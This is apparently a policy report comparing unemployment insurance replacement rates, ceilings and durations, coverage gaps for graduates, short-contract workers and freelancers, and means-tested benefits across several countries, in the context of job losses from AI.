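| Japan | 12 months insured in the last 24, or 6 in the last 12 after a dismissal | 50% to 80%, lower for higher pay | About ¥8,900 a day at ages 45 to 59, less at other ages | 90 to 330 days |
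| Canada | 420 to 700 insured hours, depending on local unemployment | 55% | About C$730 a week | 14 to 45 weeks |

Denmark's 90% rate is the highest of the eight, but a Danish employee reaches the maximum benefit at a salary well below the national average. Sweden's ceiling is also below the average wage, and Canada's is close to it. Germany counts pay up to nearly twice the average, and France up to more than four times. For workers on the average wage, Mikloš and Xu's chart places Denmark, Germany, Japan and France above the OECD average in the first month, and Sweden and Canada below it. The OECD data behind the chart are the most common international comparison of benefits, but DBnomics' *Net replacement rates in unemployment* lists them only for the minimum wage, 67% of the average wage and the average wage. They therefore leave out the higher salaries, on which ceilings matter most.

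The OECD also uses Michigan to represent the United States, which hides wide differences between states. Under the January 2026 rules, an analyst earning $150,000 a year, or about $2,885 a week, would get 40% of her gross pay in Washington, 30% in New York, 16% in California and 8% in Mississippi. Florida would pay her 10% for at most 12 weeks, a total of $3,300, whereas Washington could pay almost $30,000 over 26 weeks. Californian software workers are among those most exposed to AI, but their state's maximum of $450 a week is lower than West Virginia's $662.

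Ceilings can change by a simple vote. Michigan's maximum rises from $530 to $614 in January 2027, the Michigan Business Network reports. The British government plans a larger change, merging the jobseeker's allowance and a similar benefit for people with health conditions into a new unemployment insurance, at a rate that was £140.55 a week in 2025. Mikloš and Xu calculate that this would raise the benefit from 12% to 19% of mean earnings. It would still be a flat rate, and the government had not yet decided how long to pay it, giving 6 to 12 months as an example. Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Welfare reform bulletin October 2025* (2025) dates the change to 2028/2029.

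Elsewhere, most reforms are making benefits shorter and lower because governments need to save money. According to the OECD, Belgium is limiting unemployment benefits to two years and making them fall over time. Iceland is reducing its maximum from 30 months to 18. Slovakia used to pay 50% of past earnings throughout, and now pays 40% in the fourth month, 30% in the fifth and 20% in the sixth. Belgium had the highest income stabilisation coefficient in the EU under 2025 rules. Its new limit will barely change that figure for a one-year shock, but it would make a large difference to someone whose occupation has disappeared.

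In 2025 Ireland replaced its flat-rate unemployment benefit with one that pays 50% to 60% of earnings at the start of unemployment.

### Two office workers in five countries

Suppose two single, childless office workers aged 40 lose their jobs after many years of steady work. One earned the average wage and the other twice as much. The table shows roughly what share of their former take-home pay unemployment insurance replaces in months 1, 13 and 25, not counting any means-tested benefit. The last two columns give the total paid over two years, in months of former take-home pay.

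| Country | Average wage: months 1 / 13 / 25 | Twice average: months 1 / 13 / 25 | Two-year total, average wage | Two-year total, twice average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12% / 0 / 0 | 7% / 0 / 0 | Under 1 month | Under 1 month |
| United States (Oregon) | 75% / 0 / 0 | 40% / 0 / 0 | 4.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Germany | 60% / 0 / 0 | 55% / 0 / 0 | 7 months | 6.5 months |
| France | 70% / 70% / 0 | 70% / 50% / 0 | 12.5 months | 10 months |
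| Denmark | 55% / 50% / 0 | 30% / 30% / 0 | 12 months | 7 months |

Apart from Mikloš and Xu's 12% for the United Kingdom, these are estimates from each country's benefit formula and approximate income tax, and the rate for a real claim could differ by several percentage points. Oregon represents the United States because its figures are easy to check. Thomas & Company's *Industry News & Updates* (2026) gives the state's average weekly wage as $1,410 and its maximum benefit, from 28 June 2026, as $902. The maximum is 64% of the average wage before tax and 32% of twice the average wage. The benefit replaces a larger share of take-home pay because the worker pays less tax on it and no social security contributions. Most other states are less generous. A Florida worker on the same $1,410 would get $275 a week, less than a fifth of gross pay.

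Ceilings explain why the two workers fare so differently in Denmark and Oregon but almost alike in Germany. In Denmark both get the same cash benefit, so the share of income replaced for the better-paid worker is little more than half her colleague's. Germany would pay her more each month but for only half as long. She is therefore better protected in Germany if she finds a job within a year, but the totals are nearly equal over two years. She would be better off in France than in either country over two years, even though her benefit would fall after six months.

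None of the five pays anything in month 25. How many people reach that point depends on how fast they find work. If a jobless person has a chance p of finding work each month, the share still searching after T months is (1 − p)^T. With p at 30%, a common assumption for the American labour market, 12% are still searching after six months and about 1% after a year. If p falls to 5% because employers have stopped hiring in that occupation, 74% are still searching after six months, 54% after a year and 29% after two years. Under an American limit of 26 weeks, almost three-quarters of claimants would then run out of benefits before finding work, compared with about 12% in the first case.

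Mikloš and Xu followed British workers who became unemployed or too ill to work between 2012 and 2019, and found that 60% were still out of work six months later, when jobseeker's allowance stops. A 12-month benefit would cover about half of them for their whole time without a job.

### What benefits do to job search

The usual objection to higher or longer-lasting benefits is that people will take longer to find work. Most economists agree that they do, but dispute how much longer. In a review of 21 estimates from Europe and the United States, summarised by Mikloš and Xu, each extra month of entitlement lengthened the time without a job by a median of 0.21 months, or just under a week. Half of the estimates lay between 3 and 10 days. At the median rate, extending a British claim from six months to 12 would add about five and a half weeks to the average spell without a job, and extending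 a German one from 12 months to 24 would add about two and a half months, if the estimate holds for extensions this long.

Even these estimates may be too large, because journals favour statistically significant results. Cohen and Ganong (2024), in *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance*, combined 57 studies and found that significant estimates were eight times more likely to be published. Correcting for this reduced the average effect by a third. The OECD interprets the same work as showing that the effect is probably larger in countries that already pay generous benefits.

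There is little evidence for one argument in favour of benefits, that they let people search longer for a better job. Nekoei and Weber found that extending Austrian benefits from 30 weeks to 39 raised pay in the next job by 0.5%. Most of the other studies that Mikloš and Xu review found no effect or a negative one, with wide margins of error. The most precise of these, by Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender in Germany, found that doubling the entitlement reduced later pay by 1.4%. This may be because long absences from work damage skills, or because employers think they do.

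Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from an American research organisation, is more positive. It cites research in which longer benefits improved job matches, particularly for women, non-white workers and less-educated workers. It also cites North Carolina, where job matches and wages got worse after the state cut benefits in 2013. Both accounts can be right if the gains go mainly to people who could not otherwise afford to wait for a better job. In that case, better matches would be a weak argument for higher ceilings, since professionals with savings can often wait anyway.

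After the American recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, many claimants ran out of even their extended benefits before finding work. Equitable Growth reports that their income and consumption then fell sharply unless they could move to another programme.

Economists weigh these effects against each other with the Baily–Chetty formula. In its simplest version, the best benefit level is the one at which

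γ × Δc/c = ε

Here Δc/c is the share by which spending falls after a job loss, γ measures how much people dislike such a fall, and ε is the percentage by which time out of work rises when the benefit rises by 1%. If γ is 2 and spending falls by 10%, the left side is 0.2, and benefits are too high wherever ε is above that. If spending falls by 30%, the left side is 0.6, and a higher benefit is worth its cost unless people respond very strongly, with ε above 0.6.

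If a whole occupation disappeared, its workers would probably cut their spending more than other unemployed people do. Benefits may prolong their unemployment less, because someone with almost no vacancies to apply for cannot turn down many offers. Kroft and Notowidigdo argued on similar grounds for more generous insurance in places and periods of high unemployment. Reduced job search also has less effect on total employment when 50 former clerks compete for one post, because if one searches less hard, another will usually take it.

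But part of the objection is stronger for jobs lost to AI. Benefits linked to past pay encourage people to wait for a job like their old one, which makes sense only if such jobs return. If AI has reduced what employers will pay for translation, a translator who spends 18 months looking for a job at her old salary may end up worse off than if she had changed occupation early. The studies behind the 0.21 estimate do not settle this because they mostly cover workers whose occupations still existed. They are good evidence against the view that benefits cause most long-term unemployment, but weaker evidence on how long a programmer should be able to receive benefits.

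A broader version of the objection is that high benefits also reduce hiring. The Daily Signal's *How Much Did Extended Unemployment Insurance Increase Unemployment?*, an older article in a conservative American outlet, draws on work by Hagedorn and Manovskii. They argue that when benefits are high, workers hold out for better pay, which makes new jobs less profitable, so firms create fewer of them. A study of individual claimants would miss this effect. Cohen and Ganong compared estimates for individuals with estimates for whole labour markets and could not reject the hypothesis that the two were equal, which gives little support to the idea that benefits greatly reduce hiring.

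They also calculate that the best replacement rate for the United States would be 28%. That is well below the 50% that most state formulas promise, so their work doesn't support raising benefits across the board. It is also far above the 16% that California would pay the analyst on $150,000, or the 8% she would get in Mississippi. The best rate for high earners could be lower than this average because they have more savings to draw on, but concern about work incentives does not by itself justify ceilings that low.

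### A comparison with direct transfers

A government could also send money to households whether or not anyone in them has lost a job. *Welfare Analysis of Income-Stabilization Policies in a HANK Model with Unemployment Risk*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Grancini, Poplawski-Ribeiro and Smirnov, April 2026), compares such payments with unemployment insurance in a model of the American economy. In the model, 30% of households spend whatever they receive, while the other 70% save against bad times. Each month, about 2% of workers lose their jobs and 30% of the unemployed find one. Benefits replace half of the wage.

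The researchers then make households more cautious, so they save more and spend less. Firms sell less and post fewer vacancies, and unemployment rises. They test three responses to this recession: a temporary increase in unemployment benefits, a transfer to hand-to-mouth households only, and a transfer to everyone. They scale each policy so that public debt rises by one percentage point of GDP at its peak, and measure the gain as the permanent rise in consumption that would make households as well off as the policy does.

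| Policy | Gain in welfare, as a permanent rise in consumption | Policy needed to offset the recession (1 = a one-point rise in debt to GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment insurance | 0.36% | 0.378 |
| Transfer to hand-to-mouth households | 0.23% | 0.584 |
| Transfer to all households | 0.09% | 1.505 |

Unemployment insurance does best for three reasons. It gives money to people who will spend it. It also makes losing a job less harmful, which reassures people still in work, so they save less. The extra spending leads firms to hire, which lowers unemployment and supports spending further. A targeted transfer raises consumption more at first, but it does not reassure people in work, so its effect fades sooner. The ranking holds under different ways of funding the policies.

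The result applies to a fall in demand, and Grancini and colleagues leave lasting job losses from technological change to future research. The first two reasons should also apply to a wave of AI job losses, and reassurance may matter even more when whole professions are worried. The third would be weaker, because higher spending does not bring back an accounts department that software has replaced, although it could create jobs elsewhere in the economy.

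The model also simplifies unemployment insurance in ways that favour it. Everyone who loses a job gets half pay, with no ceiling or time limit, and benefits do not affect how hard people search for work. Grancini and colleagues acknowledge that including search behaviour and eligibility limits would probably reduce the gains. The best-performing policy is a temporary increase in benefits in response to a recession, which in practice needs either a new decision or a trigger. The model is good evidence that a dollar for the unemployed does more than a dollar for everyone, but it does not test whether 26 weeks of capped insurance would cope with displacement.

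### The American dispute

In 2026, Americans have debated whether unemployment insurance is the answer to job losses from AI. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an article in the American online magazine The Argument, argues that it is, because the system exists in all 50 states and pays people who lose their jobs whatever the reason. The article argues that nobody knows which workers AI will displace, so a programme for one group could easily help the wrong people. For example, ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the profession is now more popular than ever, so a subsidy for radiologists would have been a waste. The article accepts that unemployment insurance needs repair, because it buckled during COVID-19 and many people don't qualify or struggle to apply, but it does not specify how.

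Equitable Growth replies that US unemployment insurance was built in the 1930s for workers between jobs and for temporary recessions. It does not retrain anyone, and it can't help when many people with the same skills lose their jobs at once and need much longer to find work. Congress has extended benefits nine times in past downturns, which suggests the standing rules fall short even in the recessions they were designed for. Equitable Growth wants higher benefits, longer durations and easier access, and thinks mass displacement would also call for other policies.

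The two sides are closer than their titles imply. Both want a stronger system, and neither thinks the present one is ready. The Economic Policy Institute, a research organisation close to the labour movement, takes a similar position in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (October 2026). It recommends higher and longer benefits and standard eligibility rules across states, and questions a separate programme for workers displaced by AI. Such a programme would have to decide who qualifies, and Congress could let it lapse.

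The case for ordinary unemployment insurance is strong because claimants only have to prove that they lost a job, which they can do with a payslip and a dismissal letter. Proving that AI caused the loss would often be impossible. Insurance also starts paying within weeks, long before anyone could establish whether a wave of layoffs was temporary or permanent.

The case for extending the duration of benefits is weaker, because it relies on there being another job to find. One reader of The Argument's article argued that if AI did every job, a benefit with a time limit and a duty to search would make no sense. Without those conditions, it would pay for life those who were in the right kind of job when AI arrived, and pay nothing to students who had not yet started work. Removing the requirement to have had a job as well would turn the benefit into a universal basic income.

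That follows only if there are no jobs left to move to. If claimants have a 5% chance of finding work each month, as in the earlier calculation, about seven in ten would find a job before a two-year benefit on the Danish model ran out, compared with only about one in four under the American system's 26 weeks.

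## Graduates, freelancers and others outside unemployment insurance

Like graduates who have not yet been hired, many freelancers and some workers on short contracts do not qualify for unemployment insurance. A freelance translator whose clients switch to software has usually paid no contributions and, legally, has no job to lose. An office assistant whose short contract ends may not have worked enough months. AI could affect all three groups early, because firms can cut commissions and let contracts lapse as easily as they can stop recruiting, and young people are already falling behind in occupations exposed to AI.

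### How many people insurance misses

Even people who come straight from an insured job often do not qualify for unemployment benefit. The Bundesregierung's *Stand der Planungen für eine Modernisierung der Arbeitslosenversicherung* (2026), the German federal government's answer to questions from Green members of parliament, reports that in February 2026 about 188,000 people registered as unemployed after such a job. About 61,000 of them, nearly a third, were not entitled to benefit. The figures cover one month and do not show why people were ineligible. They also leave out new graduates and most freelancers, who do not come from an insured job, so the share of all newly unemployed people who are not entitled to benefit is probably higher.

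The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2023) found that only 26% of unemployed people in the United States who had worked in the previous 12 months had applied for unemployment benefits in 2022. The share was 37% among those who had lost a job or finished a temporary one. Of the roughly 3 million people who had not applied, 55% gave a reason related to eligibility. This group included the 32% of non-applicants who cited the way their job had ended or work that the insurance did not cover, and the 12% who had worked too little. Another 17% expected to start a job soon, and only about 3% did not know about the benefit or how to claim it.

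People judged their own eligibility, and some were probably wrong. The share who had applied rose with time out of work, from 19% of those unemployed for less than five weeks to 37% of those who had searched for 15 to 26 weeks. More people would presumably claim if lost jobs did not come back. The survey's figures exclude people who have never worked.

Coverage figures for other countries seldom use the same denominator. The OECD's broad comparison for 2016 found that fewer than one in three unemployed people in its member countries received an unemployment benefit. Canada paid regular benefits to about 40% of its unemployed people before the pandemic, and Britain's contributory jobseeker's allowance reaches fewer than one in ten of its unemployed people.

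Dolls and Lay simulated coverage in Europe under 2020 rules, before applying their shocks. Nordic and continental countries covered a much larger share of their unemployed than southern and post-socialist countries did, with the United Kingdom and Ireland in between. British and Irish coverage came largely from minimum income benefits, whereas in Denmark, Finland and France those benefits and insurance each covered about as many people. Countries with wider coverage also absorbed more of the income loss, so Dolls and Lay conclude that governments should relax their eligibility rules. The correlation alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, because countries with wide coverage also tend to pay more for longer. Admitting people with low past earnings would barely change the national coefficient, although it would matter a great deal to them.

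### Graduates who were never hired

Almost everyone looking for a first job fails the earnings tests for American unemployment insurance, which generally cover 12 months. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* reports that in 2024 about 1.2 million people went from high school into the labour market, 352,000 completed a two-year degree and 1.2 million earned a bachelor's degree. Most find work, but those who can't find a job at first often earn less and advance more slowly for years afterwards.

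In Germany, eligibility for unemployment insurance depends on the type of education. Apprentices and students on courses that combine a degree with a job pay contributions while they train, but other students do not, according to *Leistungsausweitungen und Kostenverlagerungen sind keine Modernisierung der Arbeitslosenversicherung* (2026), a statement by the employers' confederation BDA. An apprentice bank clerk whom the bank does not keep on can therefore claim at once, but a translation graduate of the same age cannot, even if she worked part-time throughout her degree.

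Denmark lets graduates claim unemployment insurance without a work record. Anyone who completes a vocational or higher course of at least 18 months can join an insurance fund within two weeks of finishing and claim a month later. Students who joined a year before graduating skip the waiting month. A childless graduate under 30 gets roughly 70% of the maximum benefit for the first three months and about half after that, for up to a year in total. Parliament shortened the period from two years and cut the rates in 2023.

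In Belgium, school leavers and graduates under 25 can claim an allowance without having paid contributions or belonged to an insurance fund. They register as jobseekers, go through a waiting period in which the employment service assesses their job search, and then receive a flat-rate allowance that depends on their age and household. The reform that limited ordinary unemployment benefits to two years also cut the maximum duration of this allowance from three years to one. Luxembourg pays most young claimants 70% of the minimum wage after about six months on the register. Sweden once let students qualify through their studies, but abolished the rule in 2007.

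These schemes were designed for graduates who need a few months to find a first job. If graduates had only a 5% chance of finding work each month, as in the earlier calculation for displaced workers, 54% would still be searching when Denmark's year of benefits ran out. The Danish rule also helps only people who have just finished a course. Someone who graduated three years ago and has lived on small commissions since would need a record of earnings to qualify.

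Equitable Growth mentions a proposal for an American jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment to people looking for work who do not qualify for insurance, including new entrants and the self-employed. A bill by Senator Ron Wyden would also widen coverage. For graduates alone, the cost looks manageable. If a quarter of the roughly 2.75 million people in the three groups above spent six months out of work on $250 a week, the allowance would cost about $4.5 billion a year, compared with the roughly $35 billion to $40 billion that states pay out in ordinary insurance in a normal year.

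### Short and broken contracts

People who move between short contracts often pay contributions for years and still fail to qualify for benefits, depending on how far back the benefit office looks. For example, a marketing assistant might work three four-month contracts with ten months between them. When the third ends, she has about ten insured months in the last 30, too few for Germany's requirement of 12. In France she has eight months in the last 24 and qualifies, since six are enough. In Canada she has about 650 hours in the past year, which is enough in regions with high unemployment but not in those where it is low.

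Germany lowers its requirement to six months for people whose jobs mostly had fixed terms of 14 weeks or less and whose pay stayed under a limit. Our assistant's four-month contracts are slightly too long to qualify. If they had lasted three months each, she would be covered despite having worked less.

Germany also exempts people from unemployment insurance if their main occupation is clearly work for which they are hired for less than a week at a time, as it might be for a dubbing actor whom studios book by the day. Others hired this way pay contributions like other employees. The federal government gives as one reason for the exemption that these workers could hardly ever earn an entitlement, so it would be unfair to charge them. That is a sensible reason not to charge them, but the exemption leaves the people with the most irregular work without cover, and the government plans no change.

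The usual American rule can also exclude people in their first job. Most states count earnings in the first four of the last five completed quarters, so if a graduate starts work in January and is laid off in August, only her pay from January to March counts. She would then fail the standard test in the many states that require earnings in at least two quarters. A number of states look at more recent earnings if a claimant fails that test.

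France has adapted the record test to irregular work. Performers and technicians in film, television and live shows qualify with 507 hours in 12 months, and the employment service recalculates their entitlement each year from their new hours. The hours must be paid employment, so the rule doesn't help illustrators who invoice their clients, and it would help actors little if studios stopped hiring them.

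### Freelancers and contractors

Employers' payroll taxes fund American unemployment insurance, and a freelance coder has no employer to pay them. Equitable Growth reports 16.5 million self-employed Americans in 2025, including independent contractors, and cites research suggesting that official data miss some of them. Britain's self-employed pay National Insurance, but their contributions do not count towards jobseeker's allowance.

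Several countries have opened a route into insurance for the self-employed:

| Country | Who is in | What the claimant must show | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Volunteers with a recent insurance record | Unemployed, with under 15 hours of work a week | Depends on qualifications if there is no recent salary |
| Austria | Volunteers, who commit for eight years | The business has ended | Depends on the contribution level chosen |
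| Denmark | Volunteers, in the same funds as employees | The business has closed | Same ceiling as for employees |
| Spain | Nearly all self-employed people, since 2019 | Closure or a severe loss, for economic or similar reasons | 70% of the income on which they paid contributions, for 4 to 24 months |
| France | All self-employed people, with no special contribution | Insolvency or a business that is no longer viable, and some past income | About €800 a month for 6 months |
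| Italy | Freelancers without a professional fund of their own | Income at least 30% below its earlier average, and under about €12,000 a year | 25% of earlier income, between €250 and €800 a month, for 6 months |

Few self-employed people join when membership is voluntary. Austria's scheme has attracted well under 1% of the self-employed. In Germany the figure was about 2% in the late 2010s, after the monthly contribution had roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2012. The German government cannot give a current figure because its statistics do not include the number of insured self-employed people.

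Price is one reason. The German contribution in 2026 is about €103 a month, or half that in the start-up phase, regardless of earnings. The benefit varies with formal qualifications, so a self-taught programmer pays as much as a colleague with a degree but gets much less. Anyone who has claimed benefits during two breaks from the business cannot rejoin.

Voluntary insurance also attracts the people most likely to claim. Suppose that 20 of 100 freelancers work in trades where 15% lose their livelihood each year, and the other 80 face a risk of 2.5%. If all 100 join and each claim costs €10,000, the five expected claims a year require a contribution of €500 each. The safer 80 would expect to get back only €250, so many of them stay out. If only the riskier 20 remain, the contribution has to rise to €1,500. Translators and illustrators can already see AI affecting their trades, which makes a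 voluntary fund harder to keep solvent now than before 2022.

The German government plans to give people who start a business more time to join. They currently have three months to apply, and the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung und Digitalisierung der Arbeitsförderung* (2026), a bill it sent to parliament in September, would give them six. The government expects the change to bring in about €2 million in extra contributions in 2029. At the 2026 rate, that equals a year of full contributions from about 1,600 people, or half contributions from about 3,200. Germany has around four million self-employed people. The longer deadline would not help established freelancers, whose deadlines passed years ago.

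Compulsory membership solves the problem of who joins, but claimants must still prove a loss. The insurers that run the Spanish scheme have rejected about half of claims in some years. The French government expected its allowance to help about 30,000 people a year, but only about a thousand received it in the first two years, when a claimant's business had to be in insolvency proceedings. Freelancers rarely go bankrupt, because someone like a translator has no stock or premises to pay for and can carry on with fewer and lower-paid jobs until she earns very little.

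Italy's scheme fits that decline better than the others because it covers a fall in income. A translator whose income fell from an average of €22,000 a year to €11,000 last year can claim without closing her business. She would get about €460 a month for six months, a quarter of her earlier monthly average. If she had earned €14,000, she would get nothing, because that is above the income limit.

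### Emergency schemes for the self-employed during COVID-19

In spring 2020 many governments had to pay self-employed people they had never insured, and they worked out those people's losses in different ways.

| Scheme | Basis for the payment | First payments | Reach | Error and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, United States | The claimant's own statement, with a minimum of half the state's average benefit | April 2020 in the fastest states, weeks later in others | Freelancers and people with too short a work record | About 36% of spending improper, by the Labor Department's estimate |
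| Self-Employment Income Support Scheme, United Kingdom | 80% of average profits on past tax returns, up to £7,500 for three months | May 2020 | 2.9 million people over five grants | A few per cent of spending |
| Fonds de solidarité, France | Fall in turnover, declared online to the tax office, up to €1,500 a month at first | April 2020 | About 2 million firms, including sole traders | Many checks only after payment |

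The American scheme reached the most varied group, including the self-employed, people whose work record was too short for ordinary insurance and some whose job offer the pandemic had cancelled. It did not cover graduates who found no vacancies. Equitable Growth reports that the expansion raised the share of unemployed people receiving benefits to as much as 88%. This figure probably overstates the scheme's reach, because some claimants were still working reduced hours and others were criminals using stolen identities.

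State offices ran the programme, and the share receiving benefits was 90% in California but 25% in Florida. Equitable Growth cites research attributing Florida's low share to its short maximum benefit duration, since more than 20% of the state's claimants exhausted their benefits in 2020, against 6% nationally. If the fifth or so of claimants who ran out had kept their benefits, Florida's rate would have been about 31%, so exhaustion cannot explain most of the gap. The state's online claims system also failed repeatedly that spring, and people who could not file a claim are not counted as having exhausted their benefits.

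At first, claimants needed no documents to show that they had worked, and Congress added that requirement only in December 2020. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later estimated fraud across all pandemic unemployment programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion. The Labor Department's 36% includes honest mistakes and payments without proper paperwork as well as fraud.

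Britain's tax authority avoided most of this by working out each grant from tax returns it already held. It invited about 3.4 million people to claim, and most received the money within six working days of applying. But the scheme opened seven weeks after it was announced, and the method excluded anyone too new to have filed a return. People who earned more than £50,000 from self-employment, or less than half of their income from it, were also excluded. Until the fifth grant, the amount did not depend on the size of the loss, so a designer who had lost a tenth of her work could get as much as one who had lost all of it.

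The French fund compared turnover with the same month a year earlier, so the payment followed the loss more closely. The tax office accepted the applicant's figure, often paid within days and recovered money later if the accounts did not match. A similar method could work for freelancers who lose clients to AI, but the previous year might not be a good baseline. The pandemic's effect on turnover was obvious and mostly temporary, so governments could treat the year before as normal. After several years of falling commissions, the previous year's turnover would already be low, and the comparison would show little loss.

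### Would wider cover invite abuse?

The German employers' confederation, the BDA, opposes even the longer application period, arguing that three months are enough to decide whether to apply. It says that opening unemployment insurance further to the self-employed could make it cover business risk, and that the state should use a separate system if it wants to protect them better. The BDA also wants benefits to match contributions, and on that ground opposes paying benefits to students who work reduced hours.

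The first argument rests on a real difficulty, because an employee cannot usually dismiss herself, but a freelancer decides how many jobs to accept, and nobody else can easily tell whether she lost a client or turned one down. In Austria, a motion published by Parlament Österreich (2025) accused the labour minister of describing a way around the ban on small jobs for benefit claimants, which was to present the work as marginal self-employment. The employment service says it cannot check such work histories. The motion is a partisan attack on one law, but sham self-employment would be a concern for any scheme that relied on claimants' own statements.

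The pandemic schemes suggest that the risk of fraud depends mainly on what records the office holds before a claim arrives. Much of the American fraud involved stolen or invented identities, which a tax record would have exposed, so it is weak evidence that real freelancers cheat more than employees do. Since 2023, EU rules have required digital platforms to report what people earn through them, so tax offices now know more about some freelancers than they did in 2020. But a translator who loses her clients in January may not be able to prove it with a tax return until the following year. An advance that she repays if the return shows no loss would close that gap, though some people would not repay.

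Insurers cannot tell from records whether a freelancer could have found more work, so they usually leave part of the loss with claimants. Italy's 25% rate leaves most of the loss with them. Such a low rate discourages people from living on the benefit, but it also provides little insurance. A higher rate with a duty to look for other work, including jobs as an employee, would be fairer to someone whose trade is disappearing.

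The BDA's demand for contributions is easier to meet than it seems. Germany already insures self-employed artists and writers, including many translators, for health and pensions through a special fund. Members pay about half the cost, and the rest comes from the state and from a levy of around 5% on the fees that firms pay for their work. Adding unemployment insurance to the fund would bring in contributions from clients who now save money by using AI, though the levy would raise less as they commissioned less work.

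Fairness is a stronger objection to an allowance for graduates than the risk of abuse. An office can easily check a diploma and its date, and a flat payment below the lowest full-time wage leaves graduates a reason to work. But graduates have not paid in, and workers on modest wages might reasonably ask why their contributions should support people who will often earn more than they do. Paying for the allowance out of general taxation would answer that complaint, but the Danish and Belgian reforms suggest it would also make the allowance easier to cut.

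## Means-tested benefits

In most rich countries, means-tested benefits are the main support for people whose unemployment insurance has run out or who never qualified for it. Graduates and freelancers can often claim them, but displaced professionals with a working partner often cannot.

### How the tests work

The benefit office first decides who belongs to the household. Couples who live together count as one unit almost everywhere, married or not. In Britain they claim jointly, and an ineligible partner's income and savings may still count, according to the government's guide for couples, *Universal Credit*. Countries differ more over adult children. An unemployed British graduate of 23 who lives with her parents can claim £338.58 a month whatever her parents earn, whereas in Germany their income and savings normally count until she is 25.

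The office then works out the most that a household of this size could receive, G, which in some countries includes rent. It subtracts an amount for income and, in some countries, another for savings:

B = G − t × (Y − A) − S

B is the benefit, Y is the household's income and A is the part of that income the office ignores. The taper, t, is the rate at which the benefit falls as income rises, and S is the deduction for savings. B cannot fall below zero, and income does not reduce the benefit if Y is less than A. A household with savings above the upper limit gets nothing, whatever its income.

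Without a deduction for savings, the benefit ends when income reaches A + G/t, where A is the income the means test ignores, G is the maximum benefit and t is the taper rate. For a childless British couple over 25, A is zero, G is £666.97 a month and t is 0.55, so the benefit ends once they take home £1,213 a month, which is less than a single full-time job on the minimum wage pays. If the benefit also covers £1,000 of rent, the cut-off rises to £3,031. A lower taper lets people keep more of what they earn but extends the benefit to better-off households. With a taper of 25%, the couple would receive some benefit until they took home £2,668, even with no rent covered.

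### Rules in five countries

The table shows the main rules in 2026 for a couple without children.

| Benefit | Maximum | Reduction for income | Savings test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit, United Kingdom | £666.97 a month, plus rent | 55% of take-home pay | Deductions above £6,000, no benefit above £16,000 |
| Grundsicherungsgeld, Germany | €1,012 a month, plus reasonable rent and heating | All take-home pay beyond an allowance of up to €348 | No benefit until savings fall to €5,000 to €20,000 a person, depending on age |
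| JobSeeker, Australia | A$763 a fortnight each | 60% of a partner's pay above A$1,440 a fortnight | A wait of up to 13 weeks, no benefit above A$499,000 for homeowners |
| SNAP food aid, United States | $546 a month in the year to September | 30% of income after deductions | Federal limit of $3,000, which many states have waived |
| Ingreso Mínimo Vital, Spain | About €950 a month | Nearly all income | About €37,000, not counting the home |

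The British system responds quickly to changes in pay because most employers report wages directly and the office recalculates the benefit every month. If a rise in wages stops the payments and wages then fall within six months, the payments restart without a new claim. But according to *Universal Credit*, the government's guide to the amounts, a household loses £4.35 a month for every £250 of savings it holds between £6,000 and £16,000, as if those savings earned about 21% a year. The office also deducts jobseeker's allowance pound for pound, so a household already on Universal Credit gains nothing from having paid contributions.

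Freelancers can claim Universal Credit, but after a year in business the benefits office usually assumes that they earn at least as much as a full-time worker on the minimum wage. A single translator with no rent to pay whose profits have dropped to £600 a month would then get nothing. She may be better off if the jobcentre accepts that translation is no longer her main occupation, although she would then have to look for other work.

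Germany tightened its savings test on 1 July 2026, when it also renamed the benefit. Previously, the first person in a household could keep €40,000 for the first 12 months, as Pappelbaum reported in the German insurance trade press, but the reform abolished that grace period. The allowance is now €5,000 for people under 30, €10,000 for those in their thirties, €12,500 for those in their forties and €20,000 from age 50, and partners can use each other's unspent allowance. Monthly benefit rates stayed the same, according to *Änderungen im SGB II ab 1.7.2026*, a notice to claimants from Landkreis Leipzig, a district in Saxony.

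The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Fachliche Weisungen § 12 SGB II* (2026), the federal employment agency's instructions to its offices, list what claimants may keep besides the allowance, including a house of up to 140 square metres, a car that would sell for up to €15,000, and pension insurance. Shares, investment funds and cryptocurrency count as savings even if their owner meant them for retirement. From January 2027, funds held in a new state-subsidised pension account will be exempt. Self-employed people who paid into no pension scheme can keep a further €9,000 for each year in business, so a freelance programmer with ten such years could keep an extra €90,000.

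Australia has no unemployment insurance, so JobSeeker is the only unemployment benefit that a laid-off employee can claim. The Department of Social Services' *Social Security Payment Parameters* (2026) put the single rate at A$833.70 a fortnight, roughly a fifth of an average full-time wage before tax. A couple with A$23,000 or more in readily available money must wait 13 weeks, according to Services Australia's *Liquid assets waiting period*, but can then claim without having spent it. The Department of Social Services raised the limit on a home-owning couple's total assets, excluding the home, from A$481,500 to A$499,000 in July 2026.

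In the United States, childless adults can get food aid through SNAP, but since a 2025 law most of those under 65 lose it after three months unless they work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month. With narrow exceptions, states can suspend this rule only where unemployment is above 10%, so suspensions would do little for people whose occupation had collapsed in an otherwise healthy local economy. TANF, the cash aid programme, serves only families with children. It reaches about one in five poor families, and federal money covers at most five years in a lifetime. A childless analyst who has exhausted her unemployment insurance can therefore expect little or no regular cash aid in most states.

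According to Eichhorst and colleagues, minimum income schemes in southern Europe were long rudimentary and tied to particular groups, such as older people, until reforms closed some of the gaps. Spain introduced a national minimum income in 2020. It is normally based on the previous year's income, with a limited exception for people whose income has just collapsed, so someone who earned a good salary last year may have to wait until next year to qualify. Applicants under 30 generally need to have lived independently for two years, which excludes many graduates who moved back in with their parents.

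### An analyst with a working partner

Suppose an analyst has lost her job and her unemployment insurance has ended. Her partner still works full time. Both are 42, and they have no children. They have savings of 40,000 in local currency, excluding pensions, and draw 1,000 a month from them to cover their bills. In Britain and Germany, the partner takes home 2,000 a month and the rent is 1,000, which the benefit office accepts in full. In Australia, the partner earns A$2,400 a fortnight before tax and the rent is A$2,000 a month.

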